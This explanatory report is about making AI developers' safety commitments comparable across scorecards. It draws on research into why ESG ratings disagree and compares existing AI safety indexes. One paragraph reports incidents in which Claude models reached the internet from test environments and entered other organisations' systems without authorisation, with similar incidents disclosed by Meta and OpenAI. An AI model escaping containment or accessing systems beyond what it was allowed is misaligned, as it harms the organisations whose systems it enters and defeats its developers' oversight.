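# Building comparable metrics for AI developers' safety commitments

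## What AI developers promise and what a comparable metric would be

AI safety commitments are promises that developers make about how they will test, secure and oversee their models. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and the severe harm these models could cause or help people cause, for example with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Developers have made these promises to governments, in policies on their own websites and in the documents they publish with new models. Several research groups now publish scorecards that score or grade multiple developers, but the scorecards are hard to compare with one another. Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, in which specialist firms score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, because two firms can rate the same company very differently.

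### Pledges, frameworks and promises about one model

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of promises to a government, agreeing to eight commitments with the White House. The commitments, which the online policy archive AGORA lists as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), include testing systems before release, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and reporting publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, when the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

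The wording of the White House commitments was loose and changed between rounds. The July text covered models more powerful than any then on the market. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that by September the text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have no obligations under the July text but substantial ones under the September text. The White House also set up no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

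In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured a second major set of pledges from 16 companies, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework, say at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. In the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promise to be publicly transparent about all this, except for details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

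A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Its name varies by company, such as Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic and Preparedness Framework at OpenAI. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* for the research organisation SaferAI, six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had still not published a framework.

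Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The developer picks a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The developer then tests its models at set times to see how close they are to the threshold. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around its weights or stricter limits on what users can get out of it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer promises to delay release or, in some frameworks, to stop development.

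METR found thresholds of this sort in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks also cover different risks. Cohere's covers malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination, while Anthropic's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and the automation of AI research. The language varies in firmness too, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers qualify steps as serious as a pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

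Other promises concern a single model. A developer may announce that outside experts will examine an upcoming model, or state in its model card (the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and limits) which safeguards will apply while people use it. Such a promise is easier to check than a general policy because it covers a specific model and usually has a date. But it lapses when the next model replaces the old one, and gives little indication of what the company will do then.

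Governments have started to turn some of these promises into legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But developers are still making new voluntary pledges. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

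### Commitment, practice, disclosure and rating

People who disagree about whether a developer "does outside testing" are often talking about different things. The developer may have promised it (a commitment), may do it (a practice), may have published an account of it (a disclosure), or may have received a score for it (a rating), and any one of these can exist without the others.

The commitment comes in several versions. In 2023 the White House signatories promised security testing before release, carried out "in part by independent experts". In Seoul the companies promised external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Under the 2026 accord, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's own controls work, and the signatories have agreed to hire one by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's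 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This differs from red-teaming because an auditor could conclude that the controls work without trying to make the model misbehave.

Practice covers who the testers are, how much access they get and for how long, and whether the company waits for their findings before it releases the model. It can lag well behind the promise. In November 2023, at the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). That was less than six months after the summit, and the report does not establish that any developer refused. But someone relying only on the November announcement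 would have counted all four as submitting to outside tests.

Disclosure is a separate matter because developers have seldom promised it. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting, so a company could test thoroughly, publish nothing and still keep its word on testing. Governments can also keep details of testing private. In August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Outsiders may then learn that a model has been evaluated without learning what the evaluators looked for. Some developers have also broken promises to disclose. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results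 and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

A rating comes last and depends on which of the other three the rater looked at. Wang and colleagues turned the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a defined question on which every developer is assessed in the same way. Internal testing, external testing and the range of risks tested were worth one point each. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero could mean that the company had not done it, had done it without disclosing it, or had disclosed too little detail to earn the point.

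Stelling and colleagues read only the text of the frameworks. They acknowledge that a developer could do well on their criterion for third-party auditing by committing to audits, even if it then chose auditors without much expertise or independence. The first scorecard therefore measures disclosure and the second measures commitment, so a developer could score high on outside scrutiny in one and low in the other without either group having made an error. Neither group could observe what developers do in practice, which is what most readers want to know.

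### Three kinds of comparability

Scores are comparable between developers when a difference in score reflects a difference in what the developers promise, do or disclose. Comparability fails most easily when a question doesn't apply to every developer being scored. For example, one White House pledge concerned labels or watermarks for AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks on it, in many cases because the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The score doesn't distinguish these companies from any that make such models and fully met the pledge.

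Scores are comparable over time if a change in a developer's score reflects a change at the developer, which requires the rater to keep the same method. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, drew on everything the companies had published. For the later one, Stelling and colleagues used only the frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others. They had good reasons for the change, but a company whose score changed between the two editions may have done nothing differently. The frameworks also change. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring the old one. Even an unchanged score can come to mean something different, since a testing routine that was adequate for one generation of models may be too weak for the next.

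Different raters' scores for the same developer are comparable if a reader can understand any gap between them. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, put Google DeepMind 15 points ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group assessed. Their own scores cover only explicit promises in the frameworks, whereas others also count things such as safety research and model cards. Groups that assess different things should sometimes disagree, so raters should not all be expected to give the same number. Their scores are comparable if each group has stated what it assessed, on what evidence and as of what date, because a reader can then find the source of the gap.

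These aims can conflict. A rater who corrects a badly chosen question makes this year's comparison between developers fairer, but this year's scores are then no longer comparable with last year's.

### Who would use such metrics

Regulators need to know whether a particular developer has met a particular duty, and an average over dozens of topics does little to help them. They may also see evidence that nobody else does, because the Seoul signatories promised to give their home governments details that are too sensitive to publish.

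Customers who build products on a developer's model have a narrower interest in the version they are buying and its operational or legal risks. A company-wide grade may make a weak model hard to spot if the company has a good policy.

Investors want to know how exposed each AI company is to risk, ideally as a single number they can compare. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market flotation contained a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", alongside a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The number investors want would measure harm to the company, such as lawsuits or lost customers, and may barely reflect harm that falls entirely on other people.

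Staff and job applicants can use a metric to see whether an employer is quietly weakening its promises, so comparability over time matters most to them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public assessment particularly when their reputation affects hiring, which gives staff and applicants some leverage. When the Seoul commitments came out, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". The public's question is the hardest to answer, because a ranking cannot establish how much is enough. The top score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment was 34%, which a reader could take as proof of leadership or of failure.

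### What the ESG comparison can and cannot offer

ESG raters such as MSCI and Sustainalytics gather what companies disclose about matters like emissions, working conditions and board independence, score each matter, and usually combine the scores into one grade that they sell to investors. Groups that score AI developers do much the same work with similar material, namely policies that companies wrote themselves and conduct that outsiders can seldom see. ESG rating is worth studying because it is decades older. Researchers have had time to measure how far its raters disagree and why, and standard-setters have had time to try remedies, some of which worked.

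The comparison with ESG ratings is weaker in two ways. First, ESG raters cover thousands of companies, enough to separate the causes of disagreement statistically, but only twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. In a group that small, one outlier can shift the whole result. Second, AI raters and the companies they rate have close ties. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework and later ranked it third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and nothing suggests that it biased the score, but such overlaps will keep occurring in a field with so few experts and companies.

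The speed at which AI changes also makes comparison difficult. A rater can compare carbon dioxide emissions across a decade because a tonne is the same quantity every year, but a test that showed in 2024 whether a model could help with a cyberattack may show nothing useful about a model from 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Metric designers face a similar dilemma, because an indicator fixed too soon may measure the wrong thing for years, while one that keeps changing can't show a trend.

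The greatest weakness of a safety scorecard is that nobody can check whether developers with good scores cause fewer catastrophes, because none have happened. Aviation and other high-risk industries improved largely by learning from accidents, and an ESG rater can at least check whether companies with good marks for workplace safety went on to have fewer injuries. Without similar evidence, a scorecard for AI developers may reward practices that turn out not to matter.

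Smaller incidents are now accumulating. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino. Raters can use these incidents as a rough check on their scores. The check is rough because the developers found and reported the incidents themselves, so a raw count would make the most watchful and candid company look the most dangerous.

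## Why ESG ratings of the same company disagree

Two ESG raters can give the same company different ratings because they assess different attributes (scope divergence), assess the same attribute differently (measurement divergence), or give it different importance (weight divergence). Each needs a different remedy, so a designer of safety metrics for AI developers would want to know which causes the most disagreement. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) measured how much each contributes to disagreement between ESG ratings, and was the first study to compare several raters using every indicator behind their scores.

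### How far apart the ratings are

Berg and colleagues used 2014 ratings from six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Each rater covered between 1,665 and 9,662 companies, and 924 companies had a rating from all six. Because the raters use different scales, Berg and colleagues rescaled each set of ratings to have an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one. A score of +1 from any rater then means one standard deviation above that rater's average.

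The correlation between two ESG raters' scores averaged 0.54 across the fifteen pairs of raters, ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation is about 0.99. The ESG raters agreed more on environmental matters (0.53) than on social matters (0.42), and least on governance (0.30).

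A correlation of 0.54 means that the raters pick up something in common, but it is too low for many of investors' uses. Other raters scored some of the companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average. In a 2020 draft of the study, Berg and colleagues counted how many companies all six raters placed in their top fifth. Each rater's top fifth held about 184 companies, but only 15 were on all six lists, which would have left few choices for an investor who required full agreement.

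Berg and colleagues give two reasons why credit raters agree much more than ESG raters do. Credit raters all predict the same event, a default, and they work from financial statements whose standards have converged over a century. ESG raters have to decide for themselves what good performance means, and they rely on company reports that follow competing standards, many of them voluntary. Raters of AI developers also lack a single event to predict and a common reporting standard.

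### Recovering each rater's method

The six raters used 709 indicators in total, from 38 at Moody's ESG to 282 at Refinitiv, and each arranged its indicators in its own hierarchy. To compare them, Berg and colleagues grouped all 709 by the attribute each was meant to measure, regardless of the data or method used. The Water category, for example, contains eleven indicators, including one from Refinitiv on water recycling and one from KLD on water stress. They created a new category whenever at least two raters had indicators for an attribute that no existing category covered.

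This gave them 64 categories (65 in the 2020 draft) and left over more than 90 indicators that only one rater used. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters, among them energy, supply chains and executive pay. Taxes were not among the ten, although many people would expect a rating of corporate responsibility to include them.

The researchers then calculated each company's category score from each rater by taking the unweighted average of that rater's indicators in the category. If a rater had two water indicators and gave a company 0.6 on one and 0.8 on the other, the company's water score from that rater would be 0.7.

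Next they estimated how much weight each rater gives each category. They used a regression, a statistical method that here searches for the set of weights that best reproduces a rater's published ratings:

```
rating = (score 1 × weight 1) + (score 2 × weight 2) + ... + error
         with every weight zero or above
```

Weights could not be negative because a better score in a category should never lower a company's overall rating. The raters' formulas are more complicated, but this simple version explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in their ratings. The 99% was for KLD, and it is less impressive than it looks because KLD published only lists of strengths and weaknesses, and the researchers built its overall rating themselves by subtracting weaknesses from strengths. The 79% was for MSCI, which uses different weights for different industries. Within a single industry, the fit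 was well above 90%.

The estimated weights differ a lot. KLD gave most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gave most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

In this step, the researchers entered a zero wherever a rater had no data on a company in some category. This treats missing information as poor performance, which is a debatable assumption. Wang and colleagues' scorecard of the White House pledges has the same weakness.

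### Splitting a gap into three parts

With each rating expressed as a weighted sum, the gap between rater A and rater B for a given company splits into three parts:

```
scope       = (C_a · w_a, categories only A covers)
              − (C_b · w_b, categories only B covers)

For the categories both cover:
measurement = (C_a − C_b) · w*
weights     = C_a · (w_a − w*) − C_b · (w_b − w*)
```

C stands for a rater's category scores and w for its weights. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. `w*` is a single set of weights applied to both raters, so any difference left in the measurement line must come from the scores. The `w*` terms cancel when the last two lines are added, so the three parts always add up to the whole gap.

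An invented company shows how this works. Rater A covers labour, water and taxes, and rater B covers labour, water and lobbying.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Water | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Taxes | 0.5 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
| Lobbying | not covered | none | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **0.71** | | **0.40** | |

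The gap between A's and B's totals is 0.31. Taxes add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to A's total and lobbying adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to B's, so scope accounts for 0.08 of the gap.

Let `w*` be the average of the two raters' weights, which is 0.55 for labour and 0.25 for water. The raters give the same score for water, but their labour scores differ by 0.4, so the measurement part is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22.

For the weights part, A's scores give 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.7 × 0.05 = −0.005, and B's give 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.7 × (−0.05) = −0.015. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.01.

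The weights part is tiny even though the raters' weights differ by 0.1 on both shared categories. A gives less weight to labour and more to water than B does, and the two effects nearly cancel. If both raters adopted the average weights for labour and water, the gap would shrink only from 0.31 to 0.30. If B instead accepted A's score for labour, the gap would shrink to 0.07.

The split depends slightly on the choice of `w*`. If `w*` is set to A's weights, measurement contributes 0.20 to the gap and weights contribute 0.03. If it is set to B's, measurement contributes 0.24 and weights contribute −0.01, because the difference in weights narrows the gap. Berg and colleagues estimate `w*` with a further regression that fits both raters' ratings at once across all 924 companies, rather than taking an average.

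Barrick Gold, a mining firm, is a real example. In the 2020 draft, Refinitiv's rating of it is 0.52 and KLD's is −1.10, a difference of 1.62. Setting aside small errors in the fitted ratings leaves a gap of 1.60, of which scope accounts for 0.41, measurement for 0.77 and weights for 0.42. About a third of the gap comes from one category, executive pay, on which KLD marked the company far lower than Refinitiv did.

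### Why measurement matters most

On average across the fifteen pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. These are shares of the variance of the gaps, which measures how widely the gap between two raters varies from company to company. Individual pairs differ greatly. Between KLD and MSCI, 81% of the divergence came from scope and only 17% from measurement. MSCI owns KLD, and the two probably drew on much the same data, which would explain the small share from measurement. Between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, measurement made up 79%.

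MSCI also raises the average for scope because it scores how relevant each issue is to each company, and no other rater in the study has an indicator for that. Every comparison with MSCI therefore shows a large difference in scope. Across the ten pairs without MSCI, the averages are about 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weights.

Weights account for only a small share of the disagreement, but they can still matter to an individual company's rating. In the 2020 draft, weights shifted ratings by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, ignoring direction, compared with 0.54 for measurement and 0.48 for scope. The effects of weights often ran against those of measurement and scope, so they added little to the total disagreement. A company that cares about its own rating therefore has reason to care about weights, but raters who aligned only their weights would still disagree almost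 as much as before.

The finding that measurement contributes more than scope to the divergence is less certain. The main result held when the researchers replaced their categories with 26 broader ones from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which writes disclosure standards, and when they used data from 2017. But when they split the divergence by a second statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weights remained a minor factor in every version.

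The line between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common and all of the divergence would have counted as scope. Broader categories increase measurement's share, which rose to 60% with the SASB categories. If one rater judges labour practices by how many workers leave and another by how many court cases the company faces, Berg and colleagues count the difference as measurement divergence, though both raters could have their facts right and be measuring different things.

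Some of the disagreement seems to be about facts. Public records show whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the average correlation between raters on this was only 0.59. The correlation was higher, at 0.92, for membership in the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative. It was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes, according to the 2020 draft. Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG had a negative correlation on lobbying, so companies that scored higher with one tended to score lower with the other.

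Part of this disagreement cancels out in the overall ratings. The average correlation between raters was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the environmental score as a whole. An overall rating can therefore hide how unreliable its components are, which is a problem for readers interested in a single component.

### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that some measurement errors follow a pattern. A rater that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others too. They call this the rater effect, which psychologists know as the halo effect. Because of it, a user who averages several ratings can't expect most of the errors to cancel, as they would if the errors were random.

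To measure it, they calculated how much of the variation in all six raters' category scores they could explain. Knowing only which company a score belonged to explained 22%, and knowing the rater as well raised this to 38%. When they repeated the comparison allowing for a company to be better in some categories than in others, the rater's identity again added about 15 percentage points.

A second test treated each rater separately. If a rater's view of a company in a few categories influences how it scores the rest, those few categories should be enough to predict the overall rating. A tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in overall ratings at S&P Global but, according to the 2020 draft, only 13% at MSCI.

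The study doesn't establish the cause. One possibility is that rating firms assign analysts to companies rather than to categories, so an analyst who admires a company scores it generously in every category. S&P Global suggested that some raters won't give a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the matching question on their questionnaire blank, and that a company that skips one question may well skip others. Commercial incentives could also contribute, though the study has no evidence that they do.

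The explanations call for different remedies. If analysts' general impressions cause the disagreement, a scorecard of AI developers could have each grader assess one indicator across all the developers, ideally with company names removed. That would not help with marks lost to unanswered questions, for which a rater would need to record "no answer" separately from "poor".

### The choice of peers

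Raters can also reach different scores from the same figures, because most of them grade a company against others in its industry and they define industries differently. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv compares with food and drink companies and MSCI compares with tobacco companies. S&P Global also has a tobacco group, but in 2014 that group had nine members and MSCI's had 36.

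Kim and colleagues found that MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics disagreed about entire industries roughly as much as they did about single companies. The researchers averaged each rater's scores across each industry, which should have removed most of the disagreement if it came only from errors about individual companies.

One simulation of why ratings diverge used indicators for which Refinitiv and S&P Global supply the same kind of raw figures, which removed differences in scope and weights. When the raw figures matched closely, different industry boundaries and peer groups accounted for about 30% of the remaining industry-level divergence, nearly eight times as much as measurement did. When the raw figures differed substantially, for example because one rater used total emissions and the other used emissions per dollar of revenue, the choice of peers mattered about half as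 much as measurement.

The 30% figure describes industry averages in a simulation of two raters, so it should not be compared with Berg and colleagues' 56%, 38% and 6%. A separate test on real ratings supports the general point. In 2014, 2016 and 2018, revisions to a widely used industry classification moved many companies into new groups. Raters then disagreed more about the affected industries, most of all on environmental scores, for which they have relatively objective data.

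A rater of AI developers, working in a smaller field, must also choose whether to score each developer relative to its peers or against a fixed description of good practice. A relative score will change if the rater adds a weak developer to the list, even if nobody's conduct has changed. Scoring against a fixed description avoids this.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

Making companies publish more, so that raters have less to guess, may not bring ESG ratings closer together. In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found that ESG raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. In other fields, disclosure goes with agreement. Stock analysts' forecasts lie closer together for companies that disclose more, and credit raters disagree less about more transparent companies.

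Christensen and colleagues used data on 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. Each company had ratings for the same year from at least two of three raters: MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, whose ratings later became Refinitiv's. The researchers put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings for one year. Disagreement averaged 12.3 points. They measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score that reflects how much ESG information a company publishes, whether or not it is flattering.

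Raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. This held after the researchers controlled for size, profitability and several other characteristics, and when they compared each company with itself in other years. Disclosure and disagreement both rose over the whole period.

This pattern alone cannot show that disclosure causes disagreement. A company that expands into new businesses, for instance, might have more to report and also become harder to rate. Christensen and colleagues therefore studied countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After a rule took effect, disagreement rose for the companies it covered relative to those it did not. Because the companies hadn't chosen the timing, this is much better evidence that disclosure caused the disagreement.

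One proposed explanation is that disclosure gives raters more to disagree about. Analysts say they follow rules of thumb when a company publishes nothing on an issue. They give the company a bad score if the issue is important in its industry, and assume it is average if hardly any company in the industry reports on the issue. Raters who use similar rules arrive at similar scores. Once a company publishes its injury rate, deaths from accidents and lost working days, each rater has to choose which figures to use and decide whether they are good.

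The software company Workday is one example. For 2015, it adopted new reporting guidelines, and its sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters, MSCI and Sustainalytics then all raised its social score. Thomson Reuters also raised its environmental score, but MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

Raters agree about secretive companies partly because they make similar guesses. When companies disclose more, raters can replace those guesses with judgements, and their ratings may diverge even as they become more informative. The study can't show whether the ratings became more informative, because there is no true measure of ESG performance to compare them with.

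In the version published in 2022, Christensen and colleagues add that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies, and that disclosure seems to increase disagreement more for outcomes. Nearly every rater will count having a diversity policy as good. The share of women in the workforce is harder to score, because a rater has to decide what share would be good for that company. Similarly, raters will probably find it easier to agree on whether an AI developer has published a safety framework than on whether its safeguards held up well enough in testing.

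Raters could therefore agree more by measuring less important things, and ESG raters already focus heavily on policies. Mirova's *Behind ESG ratings* summarises an OECD study of more than 2,000 metrics from leading rating products. The study found that 68% of the metrics measured companies' self-reported policies and activities, while 30% measured outputs such as emissions or accidents. Even for greenhouse gas emissions, which have a common unit, each product used between 1 and 47 metrics.

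Berg and colleagues found the lowest correlations between raters on governance, which fits poorly with one part of Christensen and colleagues' explanation. In Christensen and colleagues' 2019 draft, disclosure raised disagreement mainly on environmental and social matters. They suggest that governance was the exception because national codes have created a common view of what good governance is. Shared codes may help raters interpret new information, but they had evidently not brought raters' governance scores together.

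### Whether ratings should agree

In 2019, Christensen and colleagues took no position on whether the disagreement was bad, but in a later article for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, they called it "highly problematic". If nobody agrees what good performance is, ratings can mislead investors, and they do little to hold companies to account. The researchers also found that companies with more disputed ratings had more volatile share prices and were less likely to raise money from outside. These are associations, and uncertainty about a company's prospects might explain all three problems.

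Berg and colleagues object to only part of the disagreement. They regard differences in scope and weights as legitimate because people who use ratings care about different things. Someone worried mainly about climate change and someone worried mainly about child labour should be able to buy different ratings. Measurement divergence is harder to justify, at least for anyone who thinks ratings should rest on observations that others can check. If two raters disagree about a company's accident record, one of them may be wrong, and a difference in values doesn't justify the disagreement. By this reasoning, measurement is both the largest source of divergence and the least defensible, although raters who choose different indicators for the same attribute may have good reasons.

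Should a regulator then make raters use one method? Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, argue against it. A standard method would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate and remove the incentive to find a better one. It would also require a single ranking of priorities for everyone, and they draw on an old result about voting to argue that none may exist. Take three people choosing between apples, bananas and coconuts:

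- The first prefers apples to bananas and bananas to coconuts.
- The second prefers bananas to coconuts and coconuts to apples.
- The third prefers coconuts to apples and apples to bananas.

Three voters prefer apples to bananas, bananas to coconuts, and coconuts to apples, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

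The argument counts against a compulsory rating that claims to represent society's priorities. A rater can still choose weights, publish them and let readers decide whether they agree. The argument also does not apply to measurement, since people with different priorities can accept the same count of accidents.

Berg, Jay and colleagues also argue that the ratings have some value despite the disagreement. They treat each rating as a mixture of true ESG performance and noise, and use the other raters' scores to isolate the part of a rating that they share. By their estimate, noise makes up more than 60% of a score. The coefficients linking the shared part to share returns were more than twice as large as those for the raw ratings. This is good evidence that the raters detect something in common, but weaker evidence that they detect how well companies behave. If all the raters believe the same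 flattering company reports, their common mistake will also end up in the shared part.

They want regulators to standardise the information that companies disclose. Raters would have to explain their methods and report their scores under a common set of categories, but they could still reach their own verdicts. Any remaining disagreement would then be "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts". Berg (2025) still holds this view and expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome.

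Christensen and colleagues found that compulsory disclosure made raters disagree more, but they did not test the effect of uniform figures, which this plan depends on. A rule can make companies publish more without making them calculate the same figures in the same way, as disclosure standards for sustainability try to do. The two groups do disagree about what should happen once the figures are comparable. Christensen and colleagues want rules and benchmarks for what counts as good performance, while Berg fears that regulating how raters interpret the figures would hinder innovation.

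For AI developers, this suggests separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about judgments. Raters should agree on how many days outside testers had with a model before its release. If they don't, at least one has bad information or an unclear definition. They may reasonably disagree about how many days are enough, and about whether testing matters more than protecting the model's weights from theft. If a scorecard publishes the number of days separately from its verdict, readers can accept the number even if they reject the verdict.

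Ratings may also come to agree because there are fewer raters. ERM's *Rate the Raters* (2025) reports that Moody's has discontinued its own ESG scores, and in July 2024 Moody's agreed to use MSCI's. An investor who consults both companies may now find matching scores because both come from the same assessment.

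## How far existing AI safety scorecards agree

Three current scorecards cover most of the leading AI developers, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear on all of them. Among these five, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last on every scorecard. The other three rank in a different order on each.

All three scorecards assess what companies promise, do or disclose. Other groups test the models themselves. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

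### How the groups score developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, particularly from AI, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. The index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, test results, press reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered.

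Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on this evidence. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

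SaferAI's method leaves less to each grader's discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria with fixed weights, in four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (for example, with safeguards and security) and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it covers the criterion partially with few details, and 75% if it covers it thoroughly with minor gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

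One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. The scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update to its ratings.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what developers disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as training data, computing power and water, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports. For the other six, which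 included Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

A fourth scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is now mainly of historical interest because its author last updated it in September 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025) weighted its criteria by how important they are for safety and how much they reveal, and called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a redesign, describes the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. In it, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers but kept them because they seemed "much better than nothing".

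### What they found

No company did well on the institute's index. Anthropic came top with a C+ (2.66 points), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C, and Meta with a D+ (1.32). Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, where none got more than a D+ and six of the nine got an F. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that these grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

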